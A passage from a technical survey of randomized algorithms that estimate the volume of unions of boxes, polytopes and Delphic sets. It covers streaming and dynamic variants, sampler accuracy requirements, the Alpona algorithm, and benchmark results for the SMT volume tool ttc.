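Step 5 could still waste a lot of work. If a hundred classes covered the same region, the algorithm would scatter points over it a hundred times and keep only 1% of the points. The running time therefore depends on how many classes typically contain a point of the union.

Two boxes of very different shapes overlap little. For example, a 1,000 × 1 horizontal strip and a 1 × 1,000 vertical strip share at most one unit square, a thousandth of each strip's area. But a thousand horizontal strips side by side cover a whole square, and a thousand vertical strips can cover the same square. With enough boxes, two classes can therefore cover the same region even though each box in one class barely overlaps any box in the other.

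This stops being possible once the shapes differ by much more than a factor of n. Call two classes dissimilar if, on some axis, every box in one is at least n³ times as long as every box in the other. Two boxes from dissimilar classes share at most 1/n³ of the longer one's volume, and so at most U/n³. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of boxes, so the points that lie in two dissimilar classes have total volume below U/(2n). No point lies in more than n classes, so counting these points once for every class that contains them adds less than U/2.

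The classes containing any other point are pairwise similar. Their side lengths on each axis span at most about 3·log₂ n + 2 consecutive powers of 2, so at most (3·log₂ n + 2)^d classes can contain the point. The volumes covered by the separate classes therefore sum to O(log^d n) times U.

The algorithm thus scatters O(log^d n/ε²) points and spends O(log^{d+1} n) steps on each. Including the time to process the boxes, the total is

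O((n + 1/ε²)·log^{2d+1} n)

for fixed d and a constant success probability.

### When the faster algorithm is faster

For fixed d, and ignoring constant factors, the new bound beats n/ε² only if n and 1/ε² are both larger than log^{2d+1} n. The permitted error must therefore shrink as the number of boxes grows. If ε stays at 0.01, the older bound is 10,000·n, which the new bound eventually exceeds because its logarithmic factor keeps growing. If ε = 1/√n, the older bound is n² and the new one is about n·log^{2d+1} n, which is far smaller for large n.

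The slides illustrate the improvement with n = 10^6 and ε = 0.001, where n/ε² is 10^12 and n + 1/ε² is 2 × 10^6. This comparison explicitly leaves out logarithmic factors. But in the plane, the factor log₂^5 n is about 3 million, which raises the new bound to about 6 × 10^12, more than n/ε².

The next table uses n = 10^6 and the more typical ε = 0.01, with logarithms to base 2 and all constant factors ignored:

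| Dimension | log^{2d+1} n | New algorithm | Karp–Luby–Madras | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 × 10^6 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 10^10 | 10^9 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 10^10 | 10^15 |

In five dimensions, at a billion steps per second, the older sampling algorithm takes about 10 seconds, while the new bound is more than 6,000 years. The new bound is smaller only if there are more than about 10^20 boxes, however small ε is. In two and three dimensions, exact algorithms are faster than either sampling method at this size.

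These are worst-case bounds, and the new algorithm could be much faster on ordinary inputs. If all the boxes have similar shapes, they fall into a few classes, and step 5 wastes little work. The searches are harder to make fast. For a million boxes in five dimensions, log^{d+1} n is about 6 × 10^7, so the time bound for a single search exceeds the time needed to test every box. A practical version could instead store, for each grid cell, a list of the boxes that touch it. That would be fast if the lists were short, but it would lose the worst-case guarantee, because a cell can touch every box in its class. No implementation seems to have been published, and the figures above give little reason to expect one to beat the older algorithm.

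### Whether the idea extends to polytopes

The lower bound doesn't apply to an algorithm that reads the polytopes' inequalities. The hard combs also aren't convex, so they don't show that convex polytopes in low dimensions need n/ε² queries. Still, the recent method of Banerjee and colleagues for general convex bodies draws up to about n/ε² random points. The algorithm for boxes is hard to adapt because it relies on the boxes' fixed directions.

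Sorting by shape is the first step that becomes harder for polytopes. The shape of a box can be described by d whole numbers, to within a factor of 2 along each axis, but a polytope can also point in any direction. Suppose that, for each of √n directions in the plane, √n parallel rods of width 1/√n lie side by side and cover the same disk of diameter 1. No grid fits two of these directions well, because turning a rod by the angle between them moves its ends by more than its width. Each direction therefore needs its own class, and every point of the disk lies in √n classes. For boxes, a typical point can lie in a polylogarithmic number of classes, but here the waste grows like √n.

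Testing points also takes longer when the sides are slanted. Chan and Zheng (2021), in *Hopcroft's Problem, Log-Star Shaving, 2D Fractional Cascading, and Decision Trees*, describe a structure that counts the points in a half-plane in O(n^{1/3}) time after O(n^{4/3}) preprocessing. Geometric duality, which exchanges points and lines, turns this into counting how many of n half-planes contain a given point. They report a general belief that no structure can substantially improve on this trade-off between preprocessing and query time. For a million half-planes, n^{1/3} is only 100, so testing a point in the plane is still fast. But in d dimensions, their time for n points and n hyperplanes is O(n^{2d/(d+1)}), or n^{(d−1)/(d+1)} per point. With a million hyperplanes in five dimensions, that is about 10,000 steps per point, and the exponent approaches 1 as d grows. Testing a polytope is more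 complicated still, because a polytope combines several half-spaces.

Replacing each polytope with a slightly larger shape that is easier to handle doesn't avoid these problems if the polytopes are thin. Bhore and colleagues point out that enlarging every piece by a factor of 1 + ε can change the volume of the union in ways that are hard to predict. For thin rods, the question is related to the Kakeya set conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a unit segment in every direction. They add that much less is known about the conjecture in four or more dimensions than in three.

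Fat polytopes, which are about equally wide in every direction, are easier. Bhore and colleagues replace each polytope with O(1/ε^d) small cubes whose sides are proportional to ε times the polytope's diameter, and the union of the cubes approximates the original union well. In the plane, merging the squares in each polygon's interior into larger ones leaves O(1/ε) squares per polygon. Running the algorithm for boxes on all n/ε squares would take n/ε + 1/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors, which is asymptotically fewer than n/ε². In three dimensions, the same merging leaves O(1/ε²) cubes per polytope, so just listing them takes n/ε² steps and the advantage disappears.

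## Unions whose pieces arrive or disappear one at a time

The sampling methods described so far need the whole list of pieces. But some programs produce pieces one after another, perhaps billions, and can't store or revisit them. Bal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Fractional Moments in Delphic Set Streams*, give the example of sensors that each cover a box and start working at different times. The task is to update an estimate of the covered volume as sensors start, without storing every box.

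### Delphic sets

Meel and colleagues solved this problem for pieces that arrive and never leave. They state their method for subsets of a finite universe Ω. A family of such sets is Delphic if, for every set in the family, a program can find its size, draw a uniformly random element from it and test membership in it, each in O(log |Ω|) time. These three operations are Karp and Luby's three oracles in discrete form.

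The grid points in a box form a Delphic set, and so do the assignments that satisfy one term of a DNF formula. In software testing, the pairs of settings that one test covers also form a Delphic set. If a program has 1,000 on/off options, each test covers 499,500 of the 1,998,000 possible pairs of settings, one for each pair of options. The union over all tests contains every pair that at least one test covers.

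A Delphic set can be too large to list. In ten dimensions, a box with 1,000 grid points along each side contains 10^30 points, even though 20 numbers are enough to describe it. This rules out the standard streaming methods for counting distinct elements, which process every element separately.

### Erase, resample and halve

The algorithm stores some sample points and a sampling rate p, which starts at 1. When a piece P_i arrives, it takes four steps:

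1. Delete every stored point that lies in P_i.
2. Draw the number N of new points, as if each point of P_i were included independently with probability p.
3. While N plus the number of stored points reaches the storage limit, halve p, delete each stored point with probability 1/2, and thin N in the same way.
4. Draw N different random points from P_i and store them.

The algorithm estimates the union's size as the number of stored points divided by p. It draws points only in step 4, because N can be extremely large before the halvings.

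Step 1 corrects for overlap, because without it a point in ten pieces would have ten chances of being stored. Whenever a new piece contains a point, the algorithm discards the earlier results for that point and gives it one new chance. Whether the point ends up stored therefore depends only on the last piece that contains it, whereas the first-piece estimator counts each point in the first piece that contains it.

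To trace the method on A, B and C, divide every unit square into 100 grid cells, so that A and B have 800 points each, C has 400 and the union has 1,300. With a storage limit of 500, the average numbers are:

| Moment | Rate p | Stored from A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 1/2 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| B arrives, before halving | 1/2 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| After B | 1/4 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
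| After C | 1/4 | 75 | 150 | 100 | 325 |

B removes half of A's points, and C then removes a quarter of the remaining points from both A and B. Dividing the final count of 325 by the rate of 1/4 gives 1,300 cells, or an area of 13. At a fixed rate of 1/4, the standard deviation of the count is about 16, an error of 5%. But with a limit of 500 and δ = 0.05, the proven guarantee allows an error of about 41%.

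### Why a changing rate does no harm

The probability p depends on which points the algorithm happened to store, so the algorithm does not store each point of the union independently with probability p, as it would if p were fixed. Suppose the storage limit is 2 and two pieces arrive, the single points a and b. Storing both would reach the limit, so the algorithm halves p, and it halves p again if both points survive. If it stops at p = 1/2, it has stored a alone, b alone or neither, with equal probability. The chance that it stored a is then 1/3 instead of 1/2, and it never stores both.

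Chakraborty, Vinodchandran and Meel (2023), in *Distinct Elements in Streams*, withdrew the same claim about a simpler version for single elements, and pointed out that their analysis had never used it. The correct statement is that, for each k, a hypothetical sampler that used the rate 2^−k from the start would store every point of the union independently with that probability. The real algorithm always holds one of these hypothetical samples, and halving p moves it to the next. Its estimate can be badly wrong only if a sample near the appropriate rate is unusually large or small, or if an unusually large sample causes too many halvings. The chance of failure is at most the sum of the probabilities of these events.

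The algorithm also treats the points equally on average. A stored point has weight 1/p, and any other point has weight 0. When a piece containing x arrives, x gets weight 1/p with probability p, so its average weight is 1. Each halving keeps x with probability 1/2 and doubles its weight if it is kept, so the average stays at 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights, so its average is the size of the union. In the example with a and b, the estimate after the first halving is 2 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. With the remaining probability of 1/4, both points survive and the halving repeats with doubled weights. The average E therefore satisfies E = 1 + E/2, so E = 2.

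In *Verification of the CVM algorithm with a New Recursive Analysis Technique*, Karayel, Khu and colleagues (2026) checked this argument by computer for streams of single elements. They also proposed a variant that keeps a random subset of fixed size, such as exactly half the stored points, instead of tossing a coin for each point. Every thinning then frees storage, which removes the risk that all the points survive and the algorithm fails.

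In February 2026 Bhore and colleagues mentioned subtle inaccuracies in the original 2021 proof for general pieces. The July 2026 revision by Meel and colleagues fixes several bugs in the proofs, leaves the main claims unchanged, and adds a Lean formalization of the theorems and proofs. The new proof follows a sketch by Divesh Aggarwal and Maciej Obremski from the paper that introduced Pepin.

### Memory and time

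The revised algorithm sets the storage limit to the larger of 12·ln(48/δ)/ε² and 6·ln(6n/δ), where n is the number of pieces. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 8,240 points and doesn't depend on n until n exceeds 10^594. A list of a billion boxes in ten dimensions contains 2 × 10^10 numbers, while a sample of 8,240 points contains about 82,000.

The algorithm saves memory but not time. It makes up to 8,240 membership tests per box, or about 8 × 10^12 in total. The Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm with a fixed number of steps would make about 3 × 10^12 for the same ε and δ, if it had access to the whole list.

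For boxes, the time per update grows only linearly with d, which no earlier streaming algorithm had achieved. Srikanta Tirthapura and David Woodruff claimed such a bound in 2012 but later retracted it. According to Meel and colleagues, Tirthapura and Woodruff's method takes time polynomial in (log Δ)^d per box when the coordinates run from 1 to Δ.

Later work, beginning with *Estimation of the Size of Union of Delphic Sets* (Meel, Chakraborty and Vinodchandran), removed the dependence on n. *Improved Streaming Algorithm for the Klee’s Measure Problem and Generalizations* (Nandi, Vinodchandran and colleagues, 2024) reduced both memory and update time to about log² |Ω|/ε². Its algorithm keeps small samples at all rates at once and still works even if some of them are full when a piece arrives.

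This may or may not be an improvement, depending on the stream. In ten dimensions with 1,000 grid values per axis, log₂ |Ω| is about 100. For a billion pieces, log₂ n is about 30. Ignoring constants and the factors for ε, the memory bound rises from 30 · 100 = 3,000 to 100² = 10,000. The time bound falls from 30² · 100 = 90,000 to 10,000.

The best known lower bound on memory is of order log |Ω| + 1/ε². Nandi and colleagues show why a better one is hard to prove. If fast updates required memory more than linear in log |Ω|, nondeterministic machines would be more powerful than deterministic ones when both are limited to polynomial time and linear memory, and nobody knows how to prove that.

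The same samples can reveal something about depth as well. Bal and colleagues discard each point of each piece independently with probability α and then estimate the size of the union that remains. A point at depth k survives in at least one piece with probability 1 − α^k, so the expected size is

Σ r_k·(1 − α^k).

For A, B and C with α = 1/2, this is 7/2 + 15/4 + 7/8 = 8.125. Repeating the estimate for several values of α makes it possible to approximate sums such as Σ r_k·√k, if no point is too deep. The memory bound for this sum is high, growing like ε^−13.

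### Why deletions are harder

Suppose a sensor fails and its box has to be removed. If we delete C from the running example, we can't throw away all 100 points stored for it, because on average 75 of them also lie in A or B and still belong to the union. The algorithm doesn't record which ones those are.

Deletions can also leave the sample too thin. As long as pieces only arrive, the union never shrinks, so the algorithm never needs to raise the sampling rate p. If the union consists of a box of volume 10^9 and a separate box of volume 1, a sample of 8,000 points will almost certainly miss the small box. Deleting the large box then leaves the sample empty, so the estimate is zero, although the union has volume 1. The algorithm would have to raise p, but it never stored the extra points it needs.

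Bhore and colleagues give three algorithms that handle deletions in different settings. In the table, n is an upper bound on the number of operations, and an oracle query counts as one step. Memory is measured in machine words that can each hold a point.

| Algorithm | Pieces | Changes allowed | Memory | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meel and colleagues | Any with oracles | Insertions | O(log n/ε²) | O(log² n·(log log n + log(1/ε))/ε²) |
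| Bhore and colleagues, general | Any with oracles | Insertions and deletions | O(n + log⁴ n/ε²) | O(log⁵(n/ε)/ε²), averaged over updates |
| Bhore and colleagues, recent pieces | Any with oracles, volumes within a factor ρ | Insertions, oldest pieces drop out | O(log ρ·log n/ε²) | O(log²(n/ε)/ε²) |
| Bhore and colleagues, convex | Convex, fixed d | Insertions and deletions | Polylogarithmic, times 1/ε² | Polylogarithmic, times 1/ε² |

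### Arbitrary insertions and deletions

The general algorithm keeps access to every current piece, so its memory is linear in n. In the simplest case, pieces are only deleted. The algorithm then stores, with each sample point, a counter of the remaining pieces that contain it. Deleting a piece lowers the counters of the points inside it, and a point leaves the sample when its counter reaches zero. If fewer than 24·log n/ε² points remain, the algorithm makes a rough new estimate of the union's volume with the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm, chooses a higher sampling rate, and builds a new sample from the surviving pieces. Each rebuild at least doubles the rate, so there are likely to be only O(log(n/ε)) rebuilds.

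To allow insertions, the algorithm distributes the pieces over bins that hold at most 1, 2, 4, 8, … pieces. It merges each new piece and the contents of all smaller bins into the smallest bin that has room for them. Between merges, a bin only loses pieces, so the deletion method works inside it.

Jon Bentley and James Saxe introduced this scheme in 1980 for problems in which the answers for the bins determine the total. The bins' volumes don't determine the volume of the union, because pieces in different bins can overlap. Bhore and colleagues therefore give each sample point a second counter, which records how many pieces in smaller bins contain it. The estimate includes only the points for which this counter is zero, so each part of the union is counted only in the smallest bin whose pieces cover it.

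If A, B and C arrive in that order, A and B end up in the bin for two pieces, and C is alone in the bin for one. C contributes its whole area of 4. A and B cover 12, of which 3 lie in C, so they contribute 9, and the total is 13. When C is deleted, the second counters of the points it shared with A and B fall to zero. A and B then contribute 12 instead of 9, and the estimate for the whole union falls from 13 to 12.

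This was the first algorithm with polylogarithmic update time even for triangles in the plane. It is worthwhile only for long lists, because rerunning the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm, with a similarly high probability of success, takes about n·log n/ε² steps. If we ignore constant factors and use logarithms to base 2, an update with ε = 0.1 takes fewer steps than a rerun only above about 240,000 pieces. At a million pieces, it takes about a third as many. A program that rarely needs an estimate can store the list and rerun the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm each time.

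### Only the most recent pieces

If pieces disappear in the order in which they arrived, the algorithm doesn't need to store them. It keeps a separate sample of points for each sampling rate. As before, when a piece arrives, the algorithm deletes the stored points inside it and draws new ones from it, now labeling each with the current time. Each point's label is therefore the arrival time of the last piece that contains it.

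The algorithm estimates the volume of the union of all pieces that arrived at time s or later by counting the sampled points with time s or later and dividing by the sampling rate. This works because a point lies in one of these pieces exactly when the last piece containing it arrived at time s or later. In the running example, A arrives at time 1, B at time 2 and C at time 3. The points with time 1 represent an area of 3, those with time 2 an area of 6, and those with time 3 an area of 4. For s = 2, the result is 6 + 4 = 10, the area of the union of B and C.

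Each sample holds up to 100·log n/ε² points. When a sample is full, the algorithm discards its oldest points and records the time from which the sample is complete. A query uses the highest sampling rate whose sample is complete back to time s. Samples taken at higher rates are denser but don't go back as far. The user can choose a different s for every query.

### Convex pieces in a fixed dimension

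An algorithm can handle arbitrary deletions without storing the pieces if they are convex and the dimension is fixed. Each piece must also lie in [0, R]^d and contain a ball of radius r, and the bounds are polylogarithmic in nR/(εr). The ball ensures that no piece is thin enough to miss every point of a fine grid, so counting the grid points in the union gives a good estimate of its volume.

The algorithm chooses its random grid points in advance instead of drawing new ones from each piece. A hash function assigns a pseudorandom number to every grid point, and this number determines whether the point belongs to the sample at each rate. Inserting a piece adds 1 to the counter of every chosen point inside it, and deleting the piece subtracts 1 from the same counters, so a deletion exactly undoes the insertion regardless of what happened in between. A point in pieces A, B and C has a counter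 of 3. If C is deleted, the counter falls to 2 and the point still counts towards the union.

At high sampling rates there are too many non-zero counters to store, so the algorithm uses a compressed data structure called sparse recovery. This structure can return the number of non-zero counters whenever it is at most 100/ε². Above that limit, it returns only that the limit is exceeded, but it continues to process updates, so the count becomes available again after enough deletions. The algorithm can therefore use a sample that was previously too dense once the union has shrunk enough.

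The algorithm must also find the chosen grid points inside a new body without trying them all. It first encloses the body in a rotated box. It then writes the conditions on the coordinates and the hash value as linear inequalities and one linear equation in d + 2 integer unknowns. Hendrik Lenstra's 1983 method solves such systems in polynomial time for fixed d. The algorithm uses this method to list the chosen points in the box, then discards those outside the body.

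The constants are very large. The proof allows the box to have (12d⁴)^d times the volume of the body, which is about 37,000 times in the plane and 9 × 10^8 times in three dimensions. For a polytope in inequality form, one could avoid this loss by using its own inequalities in the system instead of the box's. The general algorithm and the one for recent pieces have no such dependence on the dimension, but they assume exact volumes and uniformly random points, which are hard to obtain for polytopes in high dimensions.

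## Estimating unions of polytopes with approximate volumes and samples

In high dimensions, estimating the volume of a union of polytopes by sampling has to rely on approximate volumes and approximately uniform random points. Small errors in the volumes change the estimate only slightly, but a small bias in the samplers can halve it if every sampler misses the part of its polytope that no other polytope covers.

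### How accurate the oracles must be

Bringmann and Friedrich designed their sampling algorithm to work with three kinds of error:

- The volume oracle may be wrong by a factor of 1 ± ε_V.
- The membership oracle may answer for a slightly different set, which differs from the piece in at most a fraction ε_P of its volume.
- The sampling oracle may return points whose density differs from the uniform density by up to ε_S at each point. The proof uses this as a relative error.

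The algorithm still estimates the union's volume to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with probability at least 3/4, if ε_V and ε_S are at most ε²/(47n) and ε_P is at most ε²/(47n²). For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, these limits are about 2 × 10^−7 and 2 × 10^−10. With errors this large, the algorithm makes about 5.7 million membership tests, compared with 1.8 million if the oracles are exact.

The limits are so strict because of how the proof bounds the waiting times. Each sampled point multiplies the bound on the failure probability by a factor slightly above 1, and there can be about n/ε² points. The product stays small only if each factor exceeds 1 by at most about ε²/n. The limit on membership errors is stricter by another factor of n because the misjudged regions of n pieces can add up.

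The average estimate is much less sensitive. If every volume is within 1% of the truth and every sampling density is within 1% of uniform at every point, then each of the k(x) pieces containing a point x contributes to the sampling density there with a relative error of at most about 2%. The depth estimator averages these contributions, so its mean is also within about 2% of U. More generally, relative errors of order ε change the mean by a relative error of order ε, however many pieces there are.

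The strict limits are expensive. Bringmann and Friedrich cite algorithms that estimate a convex body's volume with about d⁴/ε_V² membership queries and draw a nearly uniform point with about d³/ε_S². Setting both errors to ε²/(47n) and counting n volumes and n/ε² points gives

O*(n³d³/ε⁴ · (d + 1/ε²))

queries, where O* hides logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, so the union of convex bodies has an FPRAS. But for 1,000 bodies in ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, the expression is about 10^18, or 35 years at a billion queries per second. With errors of order ε instead, the same calculation gives about 10^10 queries, or 11 seconds. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

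### Adding weights and Boolean variables

*On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (Abboud, Ceylan and Dimitrov, 2020) extends the algorithm to DNF formulas that combine linear inequalities with Boolean variables. Weighted model integration takes each assignment of the Boolean variables, integrates a weight over the points that satisfy the formula, and adds the results. If the weight is constant and there are no Boolean variables, this is the volume of a union of polytopes.

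The algorithm turns the weight into an extra dimension. Suppose a term has weight x and requires 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 and two Boolean conditions that hold independently with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9. The integral of x from 0 to 5 is the area of the triangle 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 5, which is 12.5, so the term contributes 0.6 · 0.9 · 12.5 = 6.75. The region under the graph of a concave weight function is convex, so each term contributes the volume of a convex body in one more dimension, multiplied by a probability. The algorithm corrects for overlaps between terms as before.

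Abboud and colleagues keep the same error limits but also let the oracles fail with a small probability, as every randomized volume algorithm can. If the permitted failure probability is δ and there are n terms, each volume may fail with probability δ/(4n), so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ/4. In experiments, the method handled random formulas with up to 1,000 variables. Those experiments used an exact volume oracle, so they give little evidence of how the method performs when the volumes come from random walks.

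### A sampler that never finds half the union

The standard guarantees for random walks are weaker than the one Bringmann and Friedrich assume. They usually bound the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. If a sampler is within 0.005 of uniform in total variation distance, the probability that a sample lands in any given region of the body is within half a percentage point of the correct value. Banerjee and colleagues proved that this is not accurate enough for a 10% estimate.

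Their counterexample is a family of bodies arranged like a sunflower. All the bodies share a core, and each adds a petal that overlaps none of the others. Each petal has θ/(2 − θ) times the core's volume, so a sampler that draws uniform points only from the core has total variation distance θ/2 from the uniform distribution on any one of the bodies.

With θ = 0.01, each petal has about 0.5% of the core's volume. The 200 petals together are about as large as the core, so the union has 2.005 times the core's volume. But samplers within 0.005 of uniform may return only core points, which lie in all 200 bodies. The depth estimator then divides the sum of the volumes by 200 and returns 1.005 times the core's volume, about half the correct value, no matter how many points are drawn.

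No other way of processing the samples would help either. If the sunflower were replaced by 200 identical copies of one of its bodies, the individual volumes would stay the same, and the samplers could still return uniform points from the same core. An algorithm given only volumes and sampled points can't distinguish the two cases, although the sunflower's union is twice as large. Testing the sampled points for membership gives no further information, because they lie in every body in both cases. To find the petals, the algorithm would have to test points the samplers never return, or read the inequalities that define the bodies.

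The bodies are convex polytopes. In two dimensions, three of them can be built from an equilateral triangle with a shallow triangle on each side. Each body is the large triangle together with one of the shallow ones. In higher dimensions, the core is a regular simplex, and each petal is a pyramid on one of its facets. The pyramid's tip lies above the facet's centre and violates only that facet's inequality, so the core and one pyramid together are convex. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 facets, so this construction needs 199 dimensions for 200 petals.

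A good estimate is guaranteed if the samplers are much closer to uniform. The depth estimator always returns a value between 0 and V, so samplers within total variation distance t of uniform shift its mean by at most t·V. Since V is at most n·U, a distance of ε/n keeps the shift to at most ε·U. For 200 bodies and ε = 0.1, this distance is 0.0005, a tenth of the distance in the counterexample.

### Nearly uniform outside a small set

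Banerjee and colleagues propose a different condition on the sampler. Let h(x) be the sampler's density at x divided by the uniform density, so a perfect sampler has h(x) = 1 everywhere. The exceptional set is the set of points where h(x) differs from 1 by more than η. The sampler is (η, β)-close to uniform if this set takes up at most a fraction β of the body's volume and a sample falls in it with probability at most 2β.

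For a union of n bodies, the parameters are η = ε/32 and β = ε/(32n). The exceptional sets of all the bodies then have total volume at most β·V ≤ ε·U/32, even if they don't overlap. This rules out the sampler in the sunflower example. With 200 bodies and ε = 0.1, an exceptional set may fill only 0.0016% of a body, but that sampler ignores a petal that fills 0.5%.

The next table compares the errors that the two proofs allow for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. Alpona is the algorithm that Banerjee and colleagues designed for such samplers.

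| Error | Bringmann and Friedrich | Alpona |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of each body | 2.1 × 10^−7 | 0.0031 |
| Sampling density | 2.1 × 10^−7 at every point | 0.0031 outside the exceptional set |
| Exceptional set, as a share of the body | none | 3.1 × 10^−6 |
| Misjudged membership, as a share of the body | 2.1 × 10^−10 | none |

Alpona thus tolerates density errors about 15,000 times as large over nearly all of each body. A sampler can also meet Alpona's condition when its total variation distance exceeds ε/n. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a sampler's density is 0.3% too high in one half of a body and 0.3% too low in the other. The sampler meets the condition for any number of bodies, but its total variation distance is 0.0015, which exceeds ε/n for more than 66 bodies.

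This difference matters less for random walks, because their distance from uniform shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Lowering it from ε to ε/n takes only additional steps proportional to log n. A total variation distance of order ε/n would also be enough for Alpona, by the same argument as for the depth estimator. Banerjee and colleagues show that a sampler is (η, β)-close if its total variation distance is at most ηβ/2, and random walks are already known to reach that distance in polynomial time.

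### Alpona

Alpona uses the erase, resample and halve scheme from the streaming algorithm of Meel and colleagues, but works directly with continuous bodies. Its rate p is the intended number of points per unit of volume. For each body i, it estimates the volume as Ṽ_i and draws the number of new points from a Poisson distribution with mean p·Ṽ_i.

In a region A that body i covers last, all the points stored at the end come from that body, and their expected number is

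p · (Ṽ_i/|P_i|) · ∫_A h(x) dx.

An error in the volume therefore changes the number of points by the same factor throughout the region, while an error in the sampler changes where the points fall. Outside the exceptional sets, these errors together change the expected count by at most a fraction ε/15. Points from the exceptional sets add at most another ε/15, which leaves most of the permitted error for random variation.

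The storage limit is 576·ln(16n/δ)/ε² points, or about 730,000 for n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Alpona estimates n volumes and draws at most that many new points per body, so it may need up to 7.3 × 10^8 samples. With exact oracles, the fixed-step algorithm makes only about 3.2 million membership tests for the same accuracy. Asymptotically, however, Alpona's O(n·log(n/δ)/ε²) samples are within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound n/ε² for algorithms that use only oracles.

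As published, the algorithm starts with p = 1, which is too low for small unions. For the boxes A, B and C of the running example, it would store only about 13 points on average and have a standard error of 28%. Scaling up the coordinates first, or starting with a higher p, solves this.

### How long the random walk takes

Alpona's running time depends mainly on the sampler, for which Banerjee and colleagues use hit-and-run. From the current point, this walk chooses a random direction and moves to a uniformly random point on the line segment that the body cuts from the line in that direction. For a polytope, the m inequalities give the ends of the segment directly. The walk converges to the uniform distribution, but slowly if the body is long and thin. Let R be the radius of a ball that contains the body and r the radius of a ball inside it. The full running time is then

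Õ(n·d³·(R/r)²/ε²)

membership queries if the walks start well inside the bodies. The introduction of the paper gives a smaller bound, with max(d³, d²(R/r)²) in place of d³(R/r)², but the detailed analysis supports it only when R/r is bounded.

The exponent of n falls from 3 in Bringmann and Friedrich's bound to 1. This reduction comes partly from Alpona's looser error limits and partly from newer results on random walks, whose running time grows only logarithmically with the sampling accuracy.

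The constants are still prohibitive. The older bound on the length of one walk, due to László Lovász and Santosh Vempala, is

10^11 · d³ · (R/r)² · (ln(2R/s) + 2·ln(32/ε) + ln n),

where s is the distance from the starting point to the boundary. For a cube in ten dimensions, starting from the centre, with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2 × 10^16 steps. At a billion steps per second, a single sample point would take almost eight months.

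Banerjee and colleagues improve the bound by looking closely at the start of the walk. After one step from a fixed point, the density at a small distance q from that point is of order q^{1−d}. Each further step raises the exponent by 1, so after j steps the density is of order q^{j−d}. The volume of a thin shell at distance q grows like q^{d−1}, so the integral of the squared density behaves like

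∫ q^{2(j−d)} · q^{d−1} dq = ∫ q^{2j−d−1} dq

near zero, which is finite exactly when 2j > d. In ten dimensions this takes six steps. From then on, the mean squared error of the density shrinks by a constant factor per step, and the total length of the walk becomes

1 + ⌊d/2⌋ + O(d²·(R/r)²·(d·ln(32R/s) + ln(32/ε) + ln n)).

The terms for ε and n are smaller than in the older bound by a factor of d, but the term for the starting point isn't, so the improvement is large only for enormous lists of bodies. The paper's example has e^{d²} bodies, which is more than 10^43 in ten dimensions.

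If no point lies in more than τ bodies and τ is known in advance, β can be as large as ε/(32τ). For disjoint bodies, τ = 1, so the exceptional set may fill up to ε/32 of each body, however many bodies there are.

### Measuring the solutions of a formula

In practice, polytopes often come from a formula in linear real arithmetic, which combines linear inequalities with AND, OR and NOT. Programs called SMT solvers decide whether such a formula has a solution. In 2009, Feifei Ma, Sheng Liu and Jian Zhang wrote the first program for computing the volume of the set of all solutions. *A Tool for Computing and Estimating the Volume of the Solution Space* (2015) presents a later program, VolCE, which computes exact volumes for medium-sized formulas and estimates them for larger ones.

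The early program, and later ones based on it, cut the solutions into disjoint polytopes and add the volumes. Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025), in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, found a case in which this produced 20,595 disjoint polytopes although seven overlapping ones were enough. Their tool, ttc, keeps the overlaps and corrects for them by sampling:

1. Replace every inequality with a Boolean variable and write the formula as a circuit of AND gates and negations. Converting it to CNF in the usual way would add many auxiliary variables.
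2. List the circuit's solutions as a DNF formula whose terms may overlap. Each term is a set of inequalities and therefore a polytope.
3. Remove redundant inequalities and polytopes of volume zero.
4. Estimate the volume of each remaining polytope, and combine the polytopes with a variant of Meel and colleagues' streaming algorithm, using hit-and-run for the samples.

One of their examples is a formula whose solutions form two overlapping squares, [20,40] × [20,40] and [10,30] × [10,30]. Each has area 400 and they share an area of 100, so the result should be 700.

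Step 2 can take exponential time and produce exponentially many terms. For example, the CNF formula of 50 clauses expands into 2^50 terms. If the list of terms is short, the remaining work grows linearly with the number of polytopes.

The streaming algorithm counts elements of a finite set, so the analysis of ttc replaces each polytope with the points of a fine grid that lie inside it. The number of grid points approximates the volume well if every polytope contains a ball that is large compared with the grid spacing. For 20 cubes in ten dimensions and ε = 0.8, the ball's radius must be about 5,000 times the spacing. Alpona needs no grid because Poisson sampling works directly with volumes.

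### Test results and the missing guarantee

Shaw and colleagues tested ttc on 1,131 unions of 6 to 42 overlapping polytopes in 6 to 34 dimensions. The polytopes were rotated cubes, simplices and zonotopes (sums of line segments). Each run had one processor core and one hour, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. They compared ttc with SharpSMT, which has an exact mode called vinci and an estimating mode called polyvest.

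| Program | Solved | Mean time in seconds, counting a timeout as 7,200 |
|---|---|---|
| vinci | 142 | 6,098 |
| polyvest | 145 | 6,200 |
| ttc, ε = 0.8 | 1,112 | 255 |
| ttc, ε = 0.1 | 1,110 | 276 |

On the 142 inputs with a known exact volume, ttc with ε = 0.8 had a median error of 5.9% and a largest error of 39%. With ε = 0.1, the largest error exceeded the 10% target, which may be because ttc is allowed to miss the target with some probability. The other 970 inputs that ttc solved, mostly the larger ones, have no known exact volume to compare against.

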